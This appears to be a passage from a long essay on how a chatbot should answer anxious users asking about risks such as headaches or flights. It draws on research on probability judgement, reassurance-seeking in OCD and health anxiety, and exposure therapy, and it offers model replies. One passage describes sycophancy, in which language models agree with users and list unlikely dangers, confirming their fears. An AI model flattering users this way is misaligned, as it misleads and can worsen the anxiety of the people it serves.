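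Another experiment in the same paper failed to replicate. Forty participants chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the chance of receiving either prize was only 1%, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when it was certain. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a project on reproducible research, records no other attempt to repeat the paper's experiments, so the shock result, which matters more here, remains largely untested in its original form. *A shocking experiment* used real shocks in a different design and estimated decision weights similar to those for money, which counts against the idea that dread distorts the weights much further.

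Studies of medical choices offer better support. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) first asked students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of lotteries with the same chances of losing the amount they had named for that side effect. If emotion made no difference, the two sets of choices should have matched. In the first study, with 40 students, the choices differed 46% of the time.

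The team then worked out which of two rules best described each student's choices: multiplying outcomes by their probabilities, or ignoring probabilities and avoiding the worse outcome. In the largest study of side effects, with 96 students, the second rule best described 21% of students when the choices involved money and 76% when they involved drugs.

In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues found the same gap among 153 Belgian students. About 61% of the students seemed to ignore probability in the medical choices, and the share was almost the same whether they had to hurry or could take their time. Telling a worried user to think it over calmly may therefore not help much. *Beyond Lotteries*, an eye-tracking study of 68 people, found that participants paid less attention to probabilities as the worst outcome became more upsetting.

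"Neglect" is still too strong a word. In one of Pachur and colleagues' studies, students had to click on boxes to see the information, and in the medical problems they opened the probabilities 4.0 times per choice and the outcomes 4.5 times. They looked at the chances but seem to have made less use of them. A version of prospect theory with a more sharply curved weighting function fitted the medical choices about as well as the rule that ignores probability. The side effects were also imaginary, nobody in these experiments was afraid of dying, and the smallest chance of a side effect was 0.5%, five times the headache risk.

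### "It will or it won't"

The parents whom Abby Lippman-Hand and Clarke Fraser interviewed in the 1970s had much more at stake. They had gone to genetic counsellors to learn the odds that a future child would have a disorder. In 1979, Lippman-Hand and Fraser reported that parents tended to reduce the odds they were given to two possibilities, that it would happen or that it wouldn't. Even a low figure did not remove the first possibility, and many parents then turned to how they would cope if the child was affected.

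An anxious user may hear "1 in 1,000" in much the same way, and this evidence comes from people making real decisions. But the risks in genetic counselling are often several percent, and 25% for some inherited disorders. Parents facing such odds had good reason to keep both possibilities in mind, and we can't tell from the interviews whether a plain verdict would have served them better. Many genetic counsellors would have refused to give one, because they think the decision belongs to the parents.

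### The worst words to choose

If people sort risks into "some" and "none", a phrase that means only that a danger is possible should be especially alarming. LaCour, Serra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Getting Lost In The "Realm Of Possibility"*, using a two-option task with 3,207 participants. They used phrases such as "within the realm of possibility", which they had found in real public warnings. Participants perceived substantially more risk with these phrases than with the other formats.

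LaCour (2021), in *There is a very remote chance of inciting fear*, distinguishes "very rarely", which describes how small a risk is, from "there is a chance", which states only that the event could happen. Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) calls a related property *directionality*. "A chance" and "a possibility" direct attention to the event happening, while "a doubt" directs it to the event not happening, even if the speaker has the same probability in mind. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found that when outcomes vary in size, people associate "possible" with the largest and least likely ones. A user who reads "it's possible that this is something serious" may well think of the most serious danger.

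"This is very unlikely to be a tumour" at least emphasises how improbable a tumour is. "A brain tumour is possible but unlikely" sounds careful but puts the alarming part first, and "A tumour can't be ruled out" is no better.

LaCour and colleagues found that describing a risk in words made it seem greater than giving a number did, which favours stating the number. But when participants read "1 in X", they saw *less* risk as the stated probability went up, and percentages produced a different and contradictory pattern. "1 in X" also didn't consistently seem riskier than a percentage, contrary to most earlier findings. People who respond to numbers in this way are not judging the size of the risk, and they could use help understanding what that size means.

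### When "no" is honest

The simplest verdict is "no", and it can be accurate even when the danger is possible, because people round very small probabilities to zero in ordinary speech. Someone who says that a bridge will hold is not claiming that its chance of collapse is zero, and listeners don't take it that way. If "no" required a probability of exactly zero, no one could use it about future events.

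Whether it is honest to round a risk down to "no" depends on what the rounding leaves out. For the flight, it leaves out about 1 chance in 13.7 million. Few ordinary statements are that reliable, and the traveller has no way to act on the remaining risk, so "no" is a fair answer to the question as people normally mean it.

If an AI says "no" to people who ask whether their headache is a brain tumour, it will mislead a few of them, and those few need to know that a tumour is still possible. If one of them has a seizure next month, or a hand goes weak, they should see a doctor quickly, but they may wait if they believe a tumour has been excluded. Whether "no" is a safe answer depends on the harm of being wrong as well as the probability. An AI can safely say "no" to a 1 in 1,000 chance of rain because a person who gets wet loses very little.

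The right answer also depends on how the user words the question. "No" is a reasonable answer to "Will my plane crash?", which is about what to expect. But if the user asks "Is there any chance at all that it will crash?", "no" would be false, because the chance is tiny but not zero. The system should say that there is a chance, as there is with almost everything, and that it is too small to plan around. People with health anxiety or OCD often ask the second kind of question and want to hear that the risk is zero, which the system can't truthfully tell them.

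"Almost certainly not" is true in both cases. But it makes the danger sound more likely than it is, because readers take "almost certainly" to mean much less than 99.9%. An anxious reader may also fixate on "almost". It is still the best short answer for the headache, because it gives the right conclusion without denying the exception.

"I see no sign of it" describes the evidence. It remains true even if a tumour turns up later, so it appeals to a cautious speaker, but it tells the user less than they asked. It also implies that somebody has looked. A doctor who has checked the patient's eyes, speech and strength can reasonably say it. When a chatbot says it after reading one sentence about a headache, it is quite misleading, even though it is literally true. If the chatbot has asked about the warning signs, it can accurately say, "Nothing you've described points to a tumour." Putting that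 after "almost certainly not" gives the user a reason to believe the verdict.

The verdict at the start of this section, "This is not a tumour headache", does worse on this test because it could mean either that the headache lacks the usual warning signs or that the person has no tumour. A patient might hear the second meaning when the doctor intended the first. A chatbot should choose a sentence that has only one of these meanings.

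### Does a verdict hide a value judgement?

"I would not act on that fear" combines a probability with a judgment that a 1 in 1,000 chance is too small to act on. Critics object that the user never gets to see or question that judgment.

People do differ in how high a risk must be before they act on it. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes an international study that asked women with or at risk of osteoporosis how high their chance of a fracture would have to be before they accepted medication. The median was 10% among those who were better with numbers and 5% among the rest. At a risk of 7%, "I would take the drug" would therefore suit more of the less numerate women than of the others. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, point out that the same added risk of death means something very different to a 9-year-old and a 90-year-old. They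 also note that some people may distrust advice based on a risk category because they can tell it is meant to persuade them.

But an answer can influence readers even without a verdict. Freeman and colleagues, who surveyed 5,520 people in Britain, say that small numbers need context, and that it is "hard, if not impossible" to choose context that informs without persuading. They recommend giving a percentage together with a frequency out of 10,000, because the frequency makes the risk seem higher and so balances the percentage. They also suggest describing several imaginary people with different levels of risk, so that readers can see where they stand. These choices all affect how worried the reader will be, as does giving a bare "0.1%".

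The objection also weakens as the risk shrinks. The headache figure is one-fiftieth of the more cautious group's threshold for taking medication. But getting a scan is a different decision from taking medication, and a person who can get one easily might reasonably want it at a risk of 1 in 1,000. Few people would defend cancelling a flight over a risk of 1 in 13.7 million, so a verdict there overrides almost nobody's considered view.

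When the threshold for acting is open to dispute, the chatbot can state it: "British doctors usually arrange an urgent scan when the chance of cancer reaches about 3%. Yours is about 0.1%, so I wouldn't seek one for this headache alone." The user can then disagree with the threshold or explain why it shouldn't apply to them. *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge and screening intention* tested a bowel-cancer screening leaflet that used a shorter version of this method, with phrases such as "most people [98 out of 100]", which let readers check the words against the number.

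## The case for declining to reassure

Many therapists who treat OCD and health anxiety think that no answer, whether a number or a verdict, will settle the question for some users. They argue that once such a user has the facts, another answer keeps the anxiety going, however well the chatbot words it, because the user feels better for a while and then needs to ask again. These therapists want the chatbot to stop answering at that point and help the user live with the doubt.

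The case for declining to reassure is about people who have had a good answer and come back for the same one. Its supporters don't object to all reassurance. Jordan Karr, an OCD therapist in Oregon, writes that everyone needs some now and then, and that it can calm people down and help them get on with things.

### How reassurance keeps a doubt going

Salkovskis and Warwick (1986), in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, proposed that people with hypochondriasis (then the term for severe health anxiety) stay anxious partly because of what they do to feel safer. Someone with a headache thinks it may be a tumour, asks about it and feels relieved by the answer. Then the doubt returns, perhaps because they remember a detail they forgot to mention, and they ask again because asking worked last time. This is *negative reinforcement*, in which people repeat an action because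 it takes away something unpleasant. Each round makes the next more likely, and the person never finds out whether the fear would have faded without an answer.

*Cognitive therapy in the treatment of hypochondriasis* (Warwick, 1998) describes a patient who got a severe headache while watching late-night television. She was 90% sure it was a brain tumour, so she reread the section on brain tumours in her medical encyclopaedia and then checked her vision. Warwick thinks that seeking reassurance works like a ritual in OCD. She also points out that doctors diagnosed hypochondriasis only after reassurance had failed, because the official criteria required the patient to have persistently refused to accept it from several doctors. Some psychiatrists disagreed with her and recommended reassuring these patients regularly.

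The early evidence was thin. Salkovskis and Warwick tested their idea on two patients, with results consistent with it. Warwick later ran a trial in which 32 people received either 16 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or a place on a waiting list. The treated patients improved more on almost every measure and kept their gains for at least three months. But one therapist treated all of them, and because stopping reassurance was only one part of the treatment, the trial can't show how much it contributed.

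Patients themselves describe the cycle. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety. Both groups said relief was brief, as *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* also found among people in remission. One woman said she often thought of another question as soon as she left the consulting room. All ten people with OCD usually felt better after an answer, but only half of those with health anxiety did.

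These interviews show that the doubt comes back after reassurance, but not that reassurance causes it to, since it might have returned anyway. The researchers also recruited only people who sought reassurance excessively, which left out anyone who had asked once and believed the answer.

### Why a tiny risk is still too much

People with a strong intolerance of uncertainty find it unpleasant to be "probably fine". *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026), a thesis on how chatbots handle requests for reassurance, explains that such people keep asking even when they have good evidence that the feared thing is unlikely. They are distressed by the small chance that the evidence leaves open.

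A smaller number may therefore bring such a person no relief, and it can give them something new to doubt. If a scan lowers the chance of a tumour from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, they may wonder whether the radiologist looked at the right images. They may also doubt the first number, wondering whether it applies to people their age or whether they described the headache properly. Even a flat "no" is no better, because the person can ask how a chatbot could know.

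This explanation seems to fit OCD better than health anxiety. In Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviews, six of the ten people with OCD said they asked because they needed certainty. That motive did not emerge among the people with health anxiety, five of whom said they wanted to feel better. Some of them hardly took in the answer, and one man said he listened mostly to himself while the other person talked. Many people in both groups wanted whoever reassured them to look confident and show that they had thought about the question, which seems more like advice on how to answer than a reason to refuse.

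### What exposure therapy needs

*Exposure and response prevention* (ERP) is a treatment in which patients face a feared doubt without performing the act that relieves it. Someone who fears contamination might touch a door handle without washing afterwards, and someone who fears brain tumours might read about a person who had one without asking anybody about their own headache. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) calls ERP the psychological treatment with the most evidence for OCD and cites meta-analyses that found large effects on symptoms.

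Specialists used to explain the success of exposure therapy mainly by habituation, the fading of fear as a person stays with whatever frightens them. The newer theory, *inhibitory learning*, holds that the patient's old association between headaches and danger never disappears, but that a new association between headaches and safety competes with it. The new association forms through *expectancy violation*, a gap between what the patient predicted and what happened. To notice the gap, the patient has to stay uncertain long enough to see how things turn out.

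The person at midnight needs a prediction they can test that night, such as "If I don't find out now, I'll panic until morning." Going to bed without asking can show that this prediction was wrong, though it can't rule out a tumour. If they are asleep by one o'clock, they have learnt that they can cope with not knowing. They never test the prediction if a chatbot answers at five past twelve. Wang adds that people may then believe the reassurance kept them safe and overlook their own ability to cope, which gives them a reason to ask again the next night.

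Karr gives his clients exercises of this kind. When they feel the urge to ask for reassurance, they set a timer for five minutes before doing anything, and they lengthen the delay as they improve. They also practise answering the fear with "maybe that will happen, maybe not". By this standard, "Your headache is almost certainly harmless" is the wrong thing to tell a client in the middle of an exercise, even though it is true.

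### Why a chatbot might be worse than a relative

Relatives reassured anxious people long before chatbots did. Therapists call it *accommodation* when families answer a patient's repeated questions or help with rituals. Zaboski and colleagues say that when families do this, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. But relatives get tired of answering, and the patient then has to put up with the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that Zaboski and colleagues call *therapeutic friction*.

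They name five properties of an answer that determine how much friction is left: how fast it arrives, how fully it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the person's own fear, how hard it is to get, and how many times the person can get it. A partner woken at midnight is slow, vague and irritable, and probably won't answer a fourth time. A chatbot replies to the exact fear the person typed, within seconds and without irritation.

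Zaboski and colleagues think a chatbot could interfere with treatment by three routes.

Reassurance from a chatbot may be more compelling than reassurance from a person, because a chatbot rarely hesitates and a user can rephrase the question until the answer matches the doubt exactly. That would make it similar to what biologists call a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated version of a natural stimulus that provokes a stronger response. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one.

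Language models tend to agree with users, partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. This tendency is called sycophancy. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, a sycophantic model may treat the danger as worth discussing and list unlikely ways it could happen, which confirms the person's fear even if the tone is soothing.

When relatives keep reassuring an anxious patient, which clinicians call accommodation, a therapist can teach them to stop. A chatbot that answers the same questions takes over their role, but it doesn't reliably detect that the questions are part of a disorder, and a therapist can't bring it into the treatment.

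Zaboski and colleagues argue that a person who replied instantly, confidently and without limit would do the same damage as a chatbot. They don't want chatbots to stop answering altogether. They expect the harm to vary between products, to change with updates, and to be smaller with models that hedge more.

All of this is theory. Zaboski and colleagues report that no study has yet tested whether an AI's reassurance weakens the learning that ERP depends on. They make six predictions and say what result would count against each.

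| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns sooner after an AI's reassurance than after a person's | Time the gap before the next request, after similar episodes of each kind | The gap is as long or longer after the AI's |
| Speed, certainty, fit and repeatability cause the effect, whoever answers | Vary these properties while keeping the source the same | They make no difference, or the source still matters once they are equal |
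| Sycophantic answers weaken expectancy violation | During an exposure, give a validating or a non-committal reply before the outcome is known | Patients learn as much either way |
| Cutting AI reassurance helps as much as cutting family accommodation | Add it to ERP for a random half of patients who rely on AI this way | They do no better than with ERP alone |
| AI use explains differences in how well ERP works that patients' effort does not | Follow patients weekly, allowing for homework and work in sessions | No link remains |
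| Why patients use AI predicts their results better than how much they use it | Compare ratings of purpose with counts of questions and time spent | The counts predict as well or better |

The second prediction matters most to chatbot designers. If it is right, a developer could keep the answers but change how the chatbot delivers them, for instance by adding a delay or limiting how often a user can regenerate a reply. The prediction also conflicts with the case for a verdict, because an ordinary worrier needs a clear, confident answer that fits their situation, and according to this theory that kind of answer is the most likely to keep a compulsive asker coming back.

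### What clinicians have seen so far

Other clinicians have reached similar conclusions, mostly from their own patients. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (Friars and Flynn, 2025), a letter from two psychiatrists in Dublin, argues that chatbots give none of the social signals that a person has asked enough, so cycles of reassurance-seeking that once stopped because somebody lost patience may continue. The letter, which contains no data, suggests that doctors ask about chatbot use when they assess a patient for OCD.

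In 2026, Ashley Golden and Elias Aboujaoude published a broader model that covers anxiety disorders as well as OCD. According to Wang's summary, they think general-purpose chatbots can strengthen intolerance of uncertainty, avoidance, reassurance seeking and a compulsive need to know. Aboujaoude, who treats OCD at Stanford, explained the reasoning in an interview with Hepburn, in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* He said that after a person gets instant relief from a chatbot, nothing slower will calm the next doubt. He described a perfectionist who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and now spends ten to twelve, because the chatbot always helps him look for a better route. Aboujaoude also suspects that chatbots cause anxiety in people who had none before, but he is only starting to study that.

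The most detailed example is a teaching case in the Society of Digital Psychiatry's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use*. Ashton, aged 17, has OCD and fears skin cancer, which his father had when Ashton was about ten. At 15 he was checking his skin for about three hours a day. A year of exposure and response prevention (ERP) helped him a lot. Then he began secretly sending photographs of marks on his skin to a chatbot, which told him that they did not look obviously concerning. He felt better briefly and sent more. Within two months he was again asking his parents for reassurance and found uncertainty harder to bear.

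The Society of Digital Psychiatry describes the chatbot's replies as measured and medically reasonable. If cautious answers can restart the cycle, hedging may not protect people as much as Zaboski and colleagues expect. One of the discussion questions is whether the content of the reply matters at all, or whether the checking itself does the harm. If the checking does the harm, neither numbers nor words would have helped Ashton. But Ledley and Granof (2026) explain in *What SODP's Learning Collaborative Revealed* that the cases are hypothetical composites, so Ashton's can illustrate the theory but can't support it.

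A few reports describe real people. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression who relied on ChatGPT to write emails, make decisions and predict the future, and grew uncomfortable doing these things alone. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) studies Reddit posts about OCD and AI. Neither paper can show how common the problem is.

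The best evidence on cutting back comes from web searches. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, a review of research on anxious health searching, describes Newby and McElroy's online CBT course for health anxiety, which included exercises for searching less. Participants cut back on searching far more than a comparison group did, and this partly accounted for the fall in their health anxiety. They may also have searched less because they were already less anxious. Still, the result fits what therapists would predict, and searching the web is the older habit most similar to asking a chatbot.

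### Therapists who calculate and therapists who question the doubt

Ledley and Granof report that experienced clinicians disagreed about how to treat each of the cases. Therapists also disagree about whether patients should think about probabilities at all.

Some cognitive therapists have patients work the probability out. The Dutch psychologists Patricia van Oppen and Arnoud Arntz described the method in 1994. A patient who fears a disaster lists each step that would have to happen first, estimates the chance of each, and multiplies them. Take someone who is afraid that a cigarette will burn the house down:

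- The cigarette is still alight when they leave the room: 1 in 10.
- If so, an ember falls on the carpet: 1 in 10.
- If it does, the carpet catches fire: 1 in 10.
- If it catches, nobody notices in time: 1 in 100.

The chance of the whole chain is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The patient may have started out thinking a fire was quite likely, and comparing the two estimates shows how much their fear depended on skipping the middle steps.

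The arithmetic is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. The figures are also guesses. If all four are too low by a factor of two, the true chance is sixteen times higher, about 1 in 6,250. That is still very unlikely, so the method can correct a wild overestimate without being precise. It is less useful for the headache, because researchers have already measured the relevant chance.

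An ERP therapist would object that 1 in 100,000 is not zero, and that a patient may start repeating the calculation every evening until it feels right. Cognitive therapists can reply that the patient does the calculation once, to correct a mistaken belief. Zaboski and colleagues offer a test that could help tell these uses apart. Someone using a tool to learn stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when they feel a certain way.

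Warwick's work with the woman with the headache shows that a therapist can refuse to reassure and still weaken a false belief, by helping the patient find the evidence herself. The woman listed the causes of headaches and picked tension as the most common. She and the therapist then tensed their face and scalp muscles for several minutes, until she developed a headache much like her own. Her belief that she had a tumour fell from 90% to 50%, which was still about 500 times the base rate.

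*Inference-based therapy*, which the psychologist Kieron O'Connor and colleagues developed in Montreal, rejects both the calculation and the practice of tolerating doubt. It holds that people with OCD mistake something they have imagined for something that might really be happening. The therapist asks why the patient took the possibility seriously. The patient often answers with a story built from general facts, such as that stoves cause fires and people forget things, though nothing they saw or smelt suggested that this stove was on. On this view, anyone who answers "1 in 100,000" or "maybe that will happen, maybe not" concedes too much by treating the doubt as a reasonable question.

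This approach suits a fear with no evidence behind it, like the one about the stove. The person with a headache does have a symptom, and about one in 1,000 people who see a GP about a headache have a tumour, so the question is reasonable the first time they ask. The therapist could still ask what makes this headache different from the last forty.

### A chatbot is not the person's therapist

A therapist who declines to reassure has the patient's agreement, which a chatbot usually lacks. Before starting treatment, Warwick checks the medical records to make sure doctors have done adequate tests. She uses the patient's own experiences to explain the cycle and offers a short course of therapy. Patients who still believe they are ill afterward can go back to seeking medical treatment. Relatives learn to reply, "Hospital instructions are that I should not answer such questions," only as part of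 that plan. A chatbot that says something similar to a stranger has no test results or treatment plan to rely on, and often can't reliably tell whether the person has a disorder.

Refusing to reassure users can also hurt them. Everyone Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said they became more fearful when they could not get reassurance, and some of those with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or found someone else to ask. The researchers compare withholding reassurance with turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. A user whose chatbot refuses can open another in seconds.

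One reply from therapists is that answering a question for the fortieth time affects the person's illness, whether or not the chatbot has a treatment plan. Friends and partners aren't therapists either, yet they stop after three or four answers and nobody thinks they have overstepped. Aboujaoude asks developers to build in something similar, such as a gentle prompt when a conversation keeps returning to the same question.

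Another reply is that the patient can give the chatbot the plan. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that people in treatment instruct a chatbot, in its settings, to decline requests for reassurance or to direct repeated questions back to the therapist. Patients could also work through a series of steps, starting with one question per worry and no rephrasing, and later making small decisions without the chatbot. No one has evaluated any of this. Chatbots don't always follow such instructions, a distressed person can start a new session without them, and testing whether the block still works could become a new compulsion.

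Halldorsson and Salkovskis offer the reply that applies to most users. Three decades after Salkovskis helped start this line of argument, they suggested that patients might do better to replace reassurance with *support*, meaning encouragement or help in coping with distress. Support addresses the person's feelings without answering the question about the tumour. It may need explaining, because seven of the ten people with health anxiety could not recall ever seeking support for their fears, and five of them could not tell it apart from reassurance.

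A chatbot could explain why it is declining to reassure someone again. The sixth time someone asks about the same headache, it might reply, "I've answered this tonight, and nothing you've told me has changed. Another answer would probably help for only a few minutes. This sounds like a miserable night, so shall we work out how to get you through the next half hour?" The person can still reread the first answer or mention a new symptom.

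## The case for one full answer and a plan

A chatbot can send someone back to its first answer only if that answer is worth rereading, and "you're probably fine" isn't. People who hold the fourth view therefore want the chatbot's first reply to answer the question as well as anyone could at that point, explain the symptom, and include what would change the conclusion. The chatbot then treats the matter as closed unless something changes.

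This pattern comes from good medical consultations. GPs often see patients with headaches, send few of them for a scan, and have to send the rest home with a small doubt unresolved. Doctors have spent decades working out how to do that without lying to patients or frightening them.

### The steps of a good consultation

A good doctor starts by asking what the patient is afraid of. British medical schools teach students to find out a patient's "ideas, concerns and expectations", a formula that goes back to *The Consultation*, a 1984 textbook by David Pendleton and colleagues. Two people with the same headache may need different answers, because one has been reading about tumours while the other, whose father died of a stroke, wants to know whether it is safe to fall asleep. In Richter and colleagues' Dutch focus groups, experts wanted doctors to explore what patients already believed before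 discussing any options. One said that a doctor who begins with the medical story has already moved away from the patient's perspective.

The chatbot also has to ask about warning signs, since they distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 14. Questions delay the answer, which is hard on someone who is frightened, so it helps to explain the reason for them: "Tumours are a very rare cause of headaches. I'd like to ask a few questions so that I can tell you how likely one is in your case."

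The answer then gives the likely explanation. Someone who hears only that their headache isn't a tumour still doesn't know what is causing it, so when it throbs again an hour later, a tumour is the only cause they have in mind. "This sounds like a tension headache" gives them another explanation for the pain.

Then the doctor states the risk in words and adds a number if the patient wants one. Supporters of the first view would give the number unasked. They have a point, because a chatbot that never mentions the number has decided for the user whether to hear it, so it should at least offer the number.

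After explaining the risk, the doctor moves on to *safety-netting*, which means telling a patient which changes mean they should come back, how soon and to whom. Roger Neighbour, a British GP, popularised the idea in *The Inner Consultation* (1987). He wanted doctors to ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. The patient needs to hear the answers. A time limit matters because doctors discover some wrong diagnoses only when the patient fails to get better.

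Safety-netting also makes a firm verdict honest. A few of the people who hear "almost certainly not" will have a tumour, and they will know when to seek medical help if the chatbot has told them which symptoms to look out for. The list has to cover more than the danger the person asked about. A sudden, severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain, and a headache with fever and a stiff neck can mean meningitis. Both are more urgent than a tumour, and a chatbot that lists only the signs of a tumour could miss them.

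The doctor then checks what the patient has understood, often by *teach-back*, in which the patient explains the point in their own words. The experts in Richter and colleagues' groups thought the question should be narrow, because nobody can repeat a whole consultation. They preferred "How would you describe the two options to your husband?" to asking for a summary. The patients liked the method too, and some recalled being too anxious in earlier years to interrupt a doctor who was going too fast. A chatbot could ask, "What would make you call someone tonight?" to check whether the person has understood the part of the answer their safety depends on.

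The last step applies only if the person asks again. A second request may mean that the first answer was unclear, in which case the chatbot should explain it better. After that, it should point back to what it wrote rather than assess the danger again. A new assessment implies that the first one wasn't good enough. Its wording will also differ a little, and a person looking for a reason to doubt will notice that "almost certainly not" has become "very unlikely".

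### Comfort and explanation

Tamar Pincus, a psychologist who studies pain, and her colleagues distinguish two ways doctors reassure patients. *Emotional reassurance* (they call it "affective") means showing warmth and concern, as in "I can see how worried you are, and we'll look after you." *Explanatory reassurance* ("cognitive") means telling patients what is probably wrong, what to expect and what they can do.

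*Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (2013) reviewed 16 studies that followed patients after a consultation. Patients who received more explanation tended to be less concerned as they left, and in several studies their symptoms had improved more by the follow-up. The results for emotional reassurance were inconsistent at first, but in three of the better studies, patients who had received more of it were doing worse later.

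One theory is that comfort brings relief so quickly that patients have little reason to think the information through, and their old belief is still there when the symptom returns. But all 16 studies were observational, and doctors may well give the most comfort to the sickest or most frightened patients, which would produce the same pattern even if comfort did no harm. Randomised trials of explanations given before or after medical tests are better evidence of cause and effect.

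The distinction is still useful for chatbots because a comforting reply is easy to mistake for a helpful one. "I'm so sorry you're going through this, it must be really scary, but try not to worry" contains no information about the headache. A sentence of warmth may help a frightened person keep reading, but they also need that information.

### A model answer for the headache

The three answers below are untested examples. Clinicians would have to set the warning signs and time limits before a real product used these answers.

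Suppose the chatbot has asked its questions. The headache came on slowly during an afternoon at a screen and feels like a tight band, and the person has had others like it. They have no other symptoms, no recent head injury and no history of cancer. They are worried because a colleague has just learned she has a brain tumour, and they want to know the odds.

| What the chatbot writes | What the phrase does |
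|---|---|
| "After your colleague's news, it makes sense that you thought of a tumour." | Names the fear and offers some comfort |
| "This is almost certainly not one." | Gives the verdict in words |
| "A headache that builds slowly and feels like a tight band is usually a tension headache, and a long day at a screen can bring one on." | Gives the likely explanation |
| "Of 1,000 people who see a GP with a headache and no other neurological symptom, about 999 don't have a tumour and 1 does." | Gives the number the person asked for, and says whom it describes |
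| "I can't examine you, so that figure could be off by a factor of two or three. A tumour would still be very unlikely." | Separates doubt about the estimate from doubt about the tumour |
| "I'd expect the pain to ease within a few days." | Says what should happen if the answer is right |
| "Call an ambulance if you have a seizure, a sudden and severe headache, weakness on one side, trouble speaking, new confusion, or a fever with a stiff neck." | Names the urgent warning signs and whom to contact |
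| "You don't need to test yourself for these." | Discourages checking |
| "If you're still getting headaches in two weeks, or they're getting worse before then, book a GP appointment." | Sets a time limit |
| "Unless something on that list happens, my answer tonight stays the same." | Closes the question |
| "Just so I know I've been clear, when would you call for help?" | Checks what the person understood |

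The answer should put its conclusion near the top, before the explanation, because a person reading a screen at midnight will skim for it. In a consultation the explanation usually comes first, but the patient can watch the doctor's face while waiting for the conclusion.

### A model answer for the flight

The second person flies in the morning, has seen a forecast of storms and is afraid that turbulence will bring the plane down.

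> "No, your plane isn't going to crash. It may shake, which can feel as if something has gone wrong, but airliners can withstand far stronger turbulence than they normally meet. It's also normal for the engines to get quieter soon after take-off. If the number helps, about one passenger dies for every 13.7 million who board. It's worth keeping your seat belt on while you're sitting down, because turbulence mostly injures people who aren't wearing one. You don't have to watch for anything else. The crew will decide whether the weather is safe, and nothing you could look up tonight would help them. Do you have something to listen to when it gets bumpy?"

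After the plain "no", the answer explains the shaking and the engine noise because the passenger will experience both tomorrow, probably without a chatbot to ask. The seat belt advice is the only safety-netting the answer needs.

A list of warning signs would be useless to a plane passenger, who can't do anything about an odd noise and might spend three hours listening for one. For the same reason, the answer is meant to prevent a night of looking up the aircraft's age and the wind speed. It doesn't check the passenger's understanding because it gives them no plan that they could misremember. It ends with a question about the part of the flight that the passenger can influence.

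### A reply to the fifth repetition

By half past one, the person with the headache has asked five times since the first answer, in slightly different words, whether it could be a tumour.

| What the chatbot writes | What the phrase does |
|---|---|
| "This fear isn't letting go of you tonight, is it?" | Responds to the worry first |
| "If something new has happened since my first answer, tell me what it is." | Leaves room for a real change |
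| "If not, that answer still stands. It's further up this chat, along with the signs that would change it." | Points back without rewording anything |
| "I could write it out again, but I think you'd be asking me once more in ten minutes." | Gives the reason for not repeating it |
| "You've had upsetting news about someone you like, and you're exhausted. That would be a hard night without the headache." | Turns to what is keeping the person awake |
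| "Try leaving the phone in another room for twenty minutes. You don't have to feel calm first." | Suggests a step the person can take while still afraid |

The chatbot doesn't go through the warning signs again, because that would restart the assessment, and it doesn't end with a question about the headache. A strict exposure therapist might object that "that answer still stands" is more reassurance. It is a small amount, though, and it gives the person no new evidence to question. Leaving it out could suggest that the answer had changed.

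### Three years of panic attacks

Little research follows one person's questions to a chatbot over years. Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026), in *Can I Trust My Body?*, studied Pan's own use of ChatGPT between May 2023 and July 2026. Pan has panic disorder, which brings sudden attacks of intense fear with symptoms, such as a racing heart, that people often mistake for a heart attack. He reconstructed 43 episodes from chats, diaries and health records, and ChatGPT played a part in 31 of them. He sorted 792 of its replies by main role. Of the 636 that had a clear one, 207 explained a symptom, 155 checked whether he needed medical help, 114 reassured him, 97 were meant to interrupt his checking and 63 suggested something to do.

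In one episode he felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and told ChatGPT he was afraid he might suddenly die. It replied that this reading alone was not an emergency. He measured again and got nearly 160. Half an hour later he reported that the reading was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT pointed to the word "finally", said he had been waiting for a normal number before letting himself feel safe, and asked him not to confirm it again. He then admitted he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. ChatGPT told him to stop, to follow his doctor's advice on when to measure, and to seek urgent care for new or worsening symptoms instead of measuring repeatedly at home.

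Pan and colleagues propose that chatbots aim for *closure*, meaning that they help a person stop repeatedly checking or asking for reassurance. They suggest judging a chatbot by whether the checking stops, resumes later or becomes monitoring planned by a doctor, and by whether the person delays care they need. A conversation could end calmly and still fail on any of these. The blood-pressure episode isn't evidence for or against closure, because there is no record of whether Pan stopped measuring.

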